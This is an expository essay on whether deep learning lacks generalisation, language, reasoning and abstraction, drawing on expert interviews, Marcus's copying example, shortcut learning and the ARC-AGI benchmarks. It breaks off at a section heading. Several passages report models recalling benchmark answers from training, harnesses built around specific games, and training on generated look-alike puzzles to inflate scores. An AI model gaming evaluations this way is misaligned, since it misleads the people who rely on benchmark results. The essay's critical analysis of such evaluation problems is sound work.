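# Skills that deep learning is said to lack: generalisation, language, reasoning and disentangled abstract representations

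## The claim that deep learning lacks essential skills

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and machine translation all use it. Some researchers, called pessimists here, doubt that deep learning can reach human-level intelligence without fundamentally new ideas. They think it lacks the ability to generalise, use language, reason, and form abstract, disentangled representations (internal codes that capture what different cases have in common and represent separate features of the world separately). Others, called optimists, expect deep learning to reach human-level intelligence without such ideas.

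The dispute has continued through several generations of AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts still disagree about whether the current approach needs only more scale and incremental improvement or needs a conceptual breakthrough.

### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a connection strength, or weight, combines the results and passes a number on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, explains that in a network that handles images, the first layers may come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers to combinations such as faces. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces inside it. These patterns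 result from training and are not programmed by anyone.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the usual training procedure. The programmer runs a few examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and calculates for every weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

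This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, repeats with new batches of examples until the average error stops falling. "Gradient" refers to the collected slopes, and "stochastic" to the noise from estimating them on small batches.

The interview study *Deep limitations* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adopts a definition of deep learning whose core is the use of differentiable steps of computation to train multi-layered neural networks end to end. "Differentiable" means that the steps have slopes a computer can calculate. "End to end" means that a single network covers the whole route from raw input to final output, so training can use an error in the output to correct every layer. By contrast, language software before 2018 chained together separate modules for splitting sentences, labelling parts of speech and parsing grammar, many of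 them written by hand, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024).

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so doing well on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure the trained network's performance on those. Generalisation, in the basic sense, means performing well on examples that were not in the training data. The test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, such as the same collection of photographs.

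A language model is a network that learns from text by predicting what comes next. The first and largest stage, pre-training, runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model with further training on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer, so the reward can depend on correctness.

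Reasoning models are language models given extra training, usually reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained away the poor fit. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

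### Cremer's interviews

Earlier surveys of AI experts had mostly asked when machines would reach a given level of ability. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answer was a 50% chance within 45 years, but individual answers ranged from high confidence within a decade to a 10% chance by the end of the century. Forecasts that vary this much are of little use without the reasons behind them, which Cremer set out to collect.

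Between 2019 and early 2020, Cremer interviewed 25 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. They ranged from doctoral students to professors, and six worked in companies or institutes. Cremer chose people within each discipline for their relevance to the subject, reasoning that machine-learning researchers know their methods but have no special authority on what intelligence is. One guiding question was what deep learning would never be able to do.

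All the interviewees considered the same target, high-level machine intelligence. This meant a system, or collection of systems, that performs like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer acknowledged that no such tests existed for algorithms, and each expert was free to decide which abilities mattered.

The interviews produced a list of 40 limitations. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone, restates them as abilities still to be achieved and sketches which skills might depend on others. Several of these abilities correspond to the four skills that pessimists gave as examples.

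| Skill said to be missing | Related abilities on the list |
|---|---|
| Generalising | Cross-domain generalisation: using in one task or field what the system learned in another |
| Language | Grammar: building sentences and taking them apart by the rules. Reading comprehension: following the story, themes and characters of a long text |
| Reasoning | Causal reasoning: finding causal relations in data and generalising from them. Mathematical reasoning: finding proofs and following deductions |
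| Abstract, disentangled representations | Disentanglement: recognising the components of what one observes, and recombining them elsewhere. Variable binding: attaching symbols to learned representations so that the system can reuse them |

The matching is loose because Cremer left the limitations unsorted and kept each expert's own vocabulary. Some entries probably describe the same problem in different words. Others are not skills a network could have, such as "interpretability", which is the ability of humans to understand a network's inner workings. The experts therefore raised 40 complaints, but there are probably fewer separate obstacles. Language models have since overcome several of these limitations, most visibly in grammar.

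Cremer then looked for the points on which the disagreement turned. An issue qualified if pessimists and optimists both appealed to it in support of opposite conclusions. Five did:

- Abstraction: do present neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Generalisation: is the way networks generalise a reason for optimism about deep learning?
- Causal models: must an intelligent system build compact models of what causes what, and can deep learning feasibly build them?
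- Planning: would sufficiently complex training environments be enough for long-range reasoning and planning to emerge?
- Intervention: does a system have to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support that?

Leech and colleagues added a sixth question, whether deep learning will ever learn from a few examples as people do. When they reviewed the literature in January 2023, they considered all six questions wide open.

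The study maps arguments and cannot serve as a poll, because Cremer did not aim for a representative sample. Nor does Cremer judge who was right. Most of the interviewees worked in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco, and the selection favoured people who already knew the idea of high-level machine intelligence. One person conducted all the interviews and coded all the answers. The experts seemed to mean different things by "abstraction" and "generalisation", and they disagreed about what counts as deep learning, so part of the dispute may be verbal. The interviews ended before the 2020 release of GPT-3, the language model that first persuaded many researchers of what scale could do, and years before the first reasoning models.

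### Insight, scale and the two replies

The pessimists all believed that essential insights were missing. They often argued from the study of animal intelligence, which made them aware of how much remains unexplained. They expected deep learning to need disproportionately more data for each new feature it had to handle, so they thought simply scaling it up would be infeasible or at best wasteful. Past successes did not impress them much, since researchers might have picked the easy applications first. One interviewee described the expectation of continued progress as "blind faith unsupported by facts".

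Optimists emphasised scaling, which means giving a method more data, computation or weights without changing its principle. They had seen trained networks do well on test data, using representations the networks had learned without human knowledge of the subject, and thought new skills such as reasoning and planning might appear as networks grew. Some found it plausible that researchers had already made all the foundational discoveries. One said that "existing techniques would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", meaning computation on the scale of biological evolution.

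The case for pessimism depends on two premises, that human-level intelligence requires a certain skill and that deep learning cannot acquire that skill without a new idea. Cremer's optimists replied either that deep learning could achieve the skill within its existing framework or that the skill was not essential to intelligence. An optimist can give the first reply about grammar and the second about disentangled representations without contradiction. The pessimist has the harder task here, because both premises must be true of the same skill under the same definition.

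An argument that deep learning lacks an essential skill can easily shift between two meanings of that skill without anyone noticing. "Reasoning" can mean reaching sound conclusions from what one knows, which much paid work requires. It can also mean manipulating explicit symbols by fixed rules, which a network may well not do. If an argument uses the first meaning to show that reasoning is necessary and the second to show that networks lack it, it hasn't shown that networks lack a necessary skill.

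The term "new idea" is also vague. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published pessimistic arguments, defines "current methods" as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and acknowledges that this definition is imprecise. A pessimist can therefore describe almost any later advance as the missing insight, while an optimist can describe it as routine engineering.

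### Three senses of "missing"

People who say that deep learning lacks a skill may be making any of three claims, and it takes different evidence to refute each.

The claim that today's systems lack a skill is about particular systems at a particular date, and one system that has the skill refutes it. Such claims tend to become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts, and that none could do so reliably when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as the system. A language model that miscounts the letters in a long string may count them correctly if its harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools, lets it run a short program.

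A skill is **out of practical reach of the method** if deep learning could acquire it only with more data, computation or time than anyone can supply. Most of Cremer's pessimists seem to have meant this when they called scaling infeasible or inefficient. The optimist's remark about evolutionary amounts of compute does not contradict them, since a skill that takes that much compute to acquire is out of practical reach by most standards.

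The claim is false if someone has already paid to train a network that has the skill, without changing the basic principles of deep learning. Trends are weaker evidence. Leech and colleagues report that "scaling laws", curves that predict a network's error from its size, data and training computation, had held over eight orders of magnitude of computation. But these curves predict average error, which can fall smoothly without showing when, or whether, a particular skill will appear. What is practical also changes over time. Leech and colleagues report that the cost of the relevant computations fell by a factor of trillions in the half-century before neural networks became dominant.

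The claim that deep learning cannot acquire a skill even in principle needs a proof, or at least an argument that no amount of data and computation would help. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that shallow networks cannot express certain functions. For example, a network with no intermediate layer cannot detect that exactly one of two inputs is on. Leech and colleagues write that this result convinced two generations of researchers to avoid neural networks. However, the proof did not apply to networks with more layers, which compute such functions easily.

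Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could complete it. If they are right, the barrier applies to every kind of machine learning. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies that the proof fails. The theorem concerns the worst case over a very broad class of possible data, and learning human behaviour could be manageable even if other cases in that class are impossible. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and taking account of inductive biases, the built-in leanings of a particular learning system towards some solutions over others. The reply seems right, but it shows only that this theorem does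 not settle whether human-like intelligence is learnable.

One can refute an impossibility claim by finding an error in the proof, showing that real systems fall outside its assumptions, or producing a trained network with the skill. A trained network is the strongest evidence, because a single success with a practical amount of resources refutes all three claims. Failures are much weaker evidence. Repeated failures support the first claim, give some support to the second if they persist as networks grow, and give almost no support to the third.

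### Competence and performance

All of this assumes that one can tell whether a system has a skill. Usually the only evidence is a test, which a system can pass without having the skill or fail despite having it. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes this as the difference between what a system knows and what it does. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids attributing knowledge to machines by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely actual behaviour comes to that standard.

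A system can have a skill and still fail a test of it. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on subject-verb agreement. Language models often did worse when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence than when the experimenters checked which sentence the model rated as more probable. The direct question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar, and some models failed at that even though they tracked the grammar correctly. Too little computation can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a network had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. It favoured "jars" with few internal processing steps, but the right answer, "glow sticks", with more.

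Comparisons with people add another source of error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

An optimist could misuse the distinction to blame every failure on circumstances. To prevent this, anyone who blames a constraint for a failure should be able to remove the constraint and show the success. Firestone's account of the chimpanzee Nim illustrates such a test. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which made it much more likely that the competence itself was lacking.

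On Harding and Sharadin's definition, reported in *Just aware enough* (2026), a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. The last requirement excludes memorised answers.

When a system passes a test without having the skill being tested, it has usually relied on memorisation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a clear example from a set of 500 real programming problems that the industry had used to track progress. In one problem, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement did not clearly call for. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter in its chain of thought, along with the software version that had introduced it. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details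 of the problem text, for at least some tasks.

The same benchmark also rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. One test required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used any other name. Some errors therefore raised scores on these problems while others lowered them, and there was no reason to expect them to cancel out.

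A model's success can be partly due to memory. In a 2024 update to their review, Leech and colleagues estimated that memory accounted for 20 to 60% of success on most tasks, based on how far language models' scores fell on problems constructed to be new. Those models are old, but the method still works: researchers can test a system on problems whose answers could not have been in its training data and measure how far its score falls.

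## Generalising beyond the training data

A system's score can fall a little or a lot on new problems, depending on how they differ from its training data. Even pessimists agree that deep networks do well on new examples that resemble their training data. Researchers disagree about how well the networks handle examples from a different source and tasks they were not trained to do.

### Error inside and outside the training distribution

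Statisticians describe a source of data by its probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of every possible example. Let P be the distribution of the training data. Each example has an input x and a correct output y, and the network is a function f that turns x into an answer. A loss ℓ measures how wrong the answer is, for instance 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The network's expected error on P is its average loss over everything P could produce:

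R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

If the test cases come from another distribution, Q, the expected error is:

R_Q(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

A test set held back from the training data gives a good estimate of R_P. With 10,000 independent test examples, the chance that the measured error rate is more than two percentage points from the true one is below 1 in 1,000 for any network. The test set gives no such guarantee for R_Q, because Q may contain cases that never occur in P, and a network that makes no errors on P can still get all of those cases wrong.

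The word "generalisation" has at least four meanings in this debate:

- Generalising to similar cases means low error on new examples from P. A network trained on X-rays from one hospital reads further X-rays from that hospital correctly.
- Out-of-distribution generalisation means low error on Q. The same network also reads X-rays from a hospital with different machines and patients.
- Generalising to a new task means coping when the rule for a correct answer changes too. The system has to work out the new rule from whatever examples or feedback the task supplies.
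- Learning from few examples concerns how much data the system needs to reach a given error. A system might generalise widely but only after a million examples.

These categories are hard to apply to language models. Their training text covers so much that outsiders often cannot tell whether a test question lies outside P, and a task that looks new may closely match thousands in that text. The problem is easier to see in small networks, because the experimenter controls all of their training data.

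### A network that cannot copy odd numbers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of deep learning's best-known critics, published an example of this failure to generalise in the late 1990s and returned to it in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The task is to copy a binary number, so that 1010 gives 1010. This is the identity function, f(x) = x. Marcus trained a simple network only on even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. The network learned to copy them, but when given the odd number 1111, it output 1110.

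The cause is visible in the arithmetic of training. Take the simplest version, with four inputs x₁ to x₄, one for each digit, and four outputs y₁ to y₄. Output j is

y_j = σ(w_j1·x₁ + w_j2·x₂ + w_j3·x₃ + w_j4·x₄ + b_j)

Here w_ji is the weight from input i to output j, and b_j is an adjustable constant. The function σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and rounding gives the digit. With the usual error measure for such outputs, each training example with correct digit t_j changes the weights and the constant by

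change in w_ji = −η·(y_j − t_j)·x_i

change in b_j = −η·(y_j − t_j)

where η is the step size. In the even numbers the last input, x₄, is always 0. The change in every weight leading from x₄ is therefore something multiplied by 0, and those weights keep their small starting values however long training lasts. The last correct digit, t₄, is also always 0. Training can thus only lower b₄ and the weights from the first three digits to the last output. When 1111 arrives, the last output adds up three lowered weights, a lowered constant and one weight that never learned anything. The sum is low, so the network writes 0.

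Training on more even numbers would not help, because x₄ is zero in all of them and so its weights never change. Adding a layer between input and output would not help either. The weights from x₄ into that layer would still never change, and the weights from that layer to the last output would still only learn to keep that output off. If P is the set of even four-digit numbers and Q is the set of odd ones, the network gets every number in P right and every number in Q wrong.

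Several ordinary design choices avoid the failure:

- The network can use the same weight and constant at every position, so that y_j = σ(w·x_j + b). What it learns from the first three digits then applies to the fourth. Convolutional networks, which process images, have shared weights in this way since the 1980s.
- The designer can add a direct connection from input to output, so that the network computes x + g(x) and has to learn only the correction g. If g starts at zero, the network copies every number before any training, and the even numbers give it no reason to change.
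- The designer can feed in the number as one quantity instead of four digits. A network that computes y = w·x learns w = 1 from even numbers alone and then copies 15 as easily as 14.

Each of these works because it gives the network an inductive bias towards copying. The rules "copy the number" and "copy three digits and write 0" fit the training data equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the data. If the second rule had been the intended one, Marcus's network would have been right and the improved ones wrong. People prefer the first rule, and Marcus concluded that a mind must have some built-in machinery for applying one operation to any value.

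The example shows that a network may not learn the intended rule, however much data it gets from P. It does not show that deep learning cannot learn such rules, since shared weights and direct connections are both standard in deep learning. A pessimist can fairly reply that the designer knew what the network had to copy and chose the bias to suit. The harder question is whether a single general design has useful biases for tasks its designers did not foresee.

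### Shortcut learning

In the copying example, the data never showed what to do with a final 1. A different failure occurs when several rules fit the data and the network learns an unintended one. Robert Geirhos and colleagues called this shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

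They illustrated this with a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement. But it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape, so when the experimenters swapped the positions, it labelled the stars as moons and the moons as stars.

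An ordinary test set could not have exposed this shortcut, because position predicted the answer as well there as in training. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that researchers should routinely use out-of-distribution tests. Once researchers know about a shortcut, they can change the training data to remove it. Scattering stars and moons over the whole picture would have made position useless and forced the network to use shape. Some of the robustness of modern language models comes from varied training data, which break many accidental correlations. But this remedy moves cases from Q into P, so it leaves open how a system copes with cases nobody thought to include.

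### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made that question the centre of a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill. Enough hand-written rules or enough training data will produce a strong chess program that can do nothing else. Intelligence, on Chollet's account, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

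intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge of the task built into the system before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training situations do not provide. A table listing the right answer to every question has perfect skill but contributes nothing to the score, because its generalisation difficulty is zero. A system that learns a game from ten moves scores higher than one that needs ten million to play equally well.

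Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would produce the solutions. No general procedure can calculate such lengths, so any real test can only approximate them. Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Only the second kind is a safe test, because a developer who has seen the problem can build in the answer.

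Someone who cares only about what AI can do for the economy might reject the definition, since a system that learns inefficiently can still do the work. But the definition lets pessimists make a testable claim that deep learning needs far more experience than people do to master something new.

### Puzzles with hidden rules

With the paper, Chollet published a test now known as ARC-AGI-1 (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule, such as filling every closed outline with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run competitions on these tests. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes grids of at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Every puzzle is unique, and the solver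 needs only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer chains of rules. People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the older set and about 300 seconds on a newer one.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites a study of 1,729 crowd-workers who averaged 76% on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles and 64% on its public evaluation puzzles. For 99% of the evaluation puzzles, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the puzzle solved it. Usually nine or ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and the foundation kept it if two of them solved it within two attempts. A system that scores 90% is therefore well ahead of an average person working alone.

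Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years while language models grew. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but not on the hidden test puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, base models without extra reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

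The pessimists were right that larger models and more text would not be enough for this test. However, reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, which was the remedy, is still deep learning. Whether it counts as a fundamentally new idea depends on how one defines the term.

Small models also made progress. ARC Prize gave a 2025 paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. It reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data, and solved 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. These networks contradict the view that deep learning always needs a huge training set. They are also a reason for caution about what the test measures, because networks trained only on grid puzzles scored far higher on it than GPT-4o, a general-purpose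 model.

The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, four teams passed the 85% threshold on the hidden puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to results that the foundation released on 4 December and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the winning systems run offline.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model each write programs to transform the grids and test those programs on the examples. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to many design, inference and training choices combined, rather than to any single component.

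### How much special training explains

The foundation itself doubts that scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 still measure what Chollet wanted. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could defeat the tests without copying any hidden puzzles. A model generates new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeats the cycle until it has covered millions of puzzles. Almost any hidden puzzle is then similar to one from training, so Q, in the notation above, has become part of P.

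As evidence, the foundation cites a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt included neither the test's name nor the colour code. In its chain of thought, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This shows that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but not how much they contributed to the score. Some exposure was to be expected, since anyone can download the public puzzles.

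The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* takes the harsher view that the industry passed the test merely by optimising for it. It describes a solver from the company Poetiq that has GPT-5.2 write, run and repair code for each puzzle. One critic objected that this might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq granted that the solver was specialised but said the larger system behind it was for general use.

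Special training probably explains the performance of the competition entries, which their makers built for these puzzles. It is also a plausible explanation for general models' performance, but its effect is hard for outsiders to measure. A static test with thousands of public examples could not settle the question, and the foundation replaced it.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

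The foundation took several precautions against shortcuts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid similarity to existing video games. They considered two of the new games too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 games are public. The 110 private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

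The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to set the human standard. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level, and a cap stops a very fast solution from earning much more than 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. The foundation stops a run after five times the human figure, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. Slowness alone therefore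 cannot explain a very low total, which means that the system failed to complete levels.

This standard is demanding for people too, because it leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

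At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Completing only the first level at human speed would have earned about 7% in a game with five levels. Nine months later, one model had a perfect score.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
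| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March scores come from *ARC-AGI-3*, the December scores from Faisal, both July scores from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

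The two columns differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games although it had solved an open problem in mathematics. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's private chain of thought after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

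OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the chain of thought from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The foundation had earlier studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that it traced their scores of under 1% to three recurring errors in reasoning. OpenAI's experiment suggests that forgetting caused at least part of what had looked like poor reasoning. The experiment also passes the test for excuses described earlier, because OpenAI removed the constraint it blamed and showed the improvement with the same weights.

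GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. Under the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With its memory intact, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting. Apparently, the model used much of its reasoning under the standard harness to recover what it had already worked out. Runs with OpenAI's settings were also about 3.7 times faster.

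But a harness can also contain the answer. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's builders had included a strategy that suited only some games.

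In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which pushes the average up, but reruns alone probably don't explain so large a gain. The model could evidently do each step, but people had told it which steps to take.

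The Decoder reports that Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that any customer can use. That seems right for testing generalisation. Human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that also does so is the fairer comparison. The standard harness tests the narrower skill of choosing what to write down. The foundation expects a future general intelligence to manage that as well, and it now publishes both scores.

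### What counts as new, and at what price

ARC Prize reports that Astra, with its memory intact, used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that even a system able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. But once a leading model has the rules of a game right, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. For games of this kind, the claim that deep learning cannot learn a new task from little experience is now false.

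The score measures efficiency only by the number of moves in the game and ignores the computation between them. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's formula would also count the prior knowledge and experience a system brings to the task. A model trained on much of the internet brings a great deal, though so does an adult who has spent decades handling objects.

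It is unclear how new the games were to Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, as may have happened with the earlier puzzles. On the day of Astra's results, Marcus observed that outsiders knew little about how the system works (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's best score under the same standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, and such a fast rise is at least compatible with practice on similar games.

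But such practice is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the private games have their own rules, which a player who has only learned the format still has to discover. There is also some evidence from outside these games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ends, though the model may have known the original game. According to Faisal, the foundation itself pointed to mathematics, where Levent Alpöge and the model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no model could have memorised.

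However, mathematics and the games both have fixed rules and unambiguous criteria for success. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and closed, and that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In April 2026 the foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models do well only where they have broad knowledge of a field and a program can check their answers during training, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's success five months later weakens the claim about knowledge, since players are not told the rules of each game, but does not affect the claim about checking. Marcus called Astra impressive but predicted many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. For Marcus, the key unknown is how robustly Astra can model new situations.

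The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The $700,000 grand prize for open systems on ARC-AGI-3 also remains unclaimed, although Tufa Labs won this year's competition with 72.56%. The shortfall may be due as much to limited hardware as to a fundamental limit of the approach, since Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, had one graphics processor and nine hours.

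### Learning during a task and learning in training

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people, and called this a fundamental problem. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought today's models resemble the first.

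People may need less data than deep learning models because evolution has already done much of their training. Sutskever accepted this explanation for sight and movement, which our ancestors practised for hundreds of millions of years. But reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and people still learn them from comparatively little data. Sutskever inferred that people have a better method of learning as well as a better starting point. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because older abilities, such as keeping track of objects or other people's intentions, may help people learn the recent skills.

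Results on ARC-AGI-3 address only part of this complaint. The benchmark measures what a model learns during a task, while its weights stay fixed and everything it discovers goes into its context, the text it can read as it works. The best models now match or beat most people at this kind of learning on short games. Sutskever was mainly concerned with training, which changes the weights and gives the model its lasting skills. Models still need vastly more data than people do for training, as the comparison with a child learning to talk shows. Frieder's system shows how far a model can get without changing its weights during play. It records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and rereads them when its context fills up. A person who has played a hundred such games gets better at the next one, but a model with fixed weights improves only as far as its notes allow,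 until someone trains it again.

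## Recombining known parts in new ways

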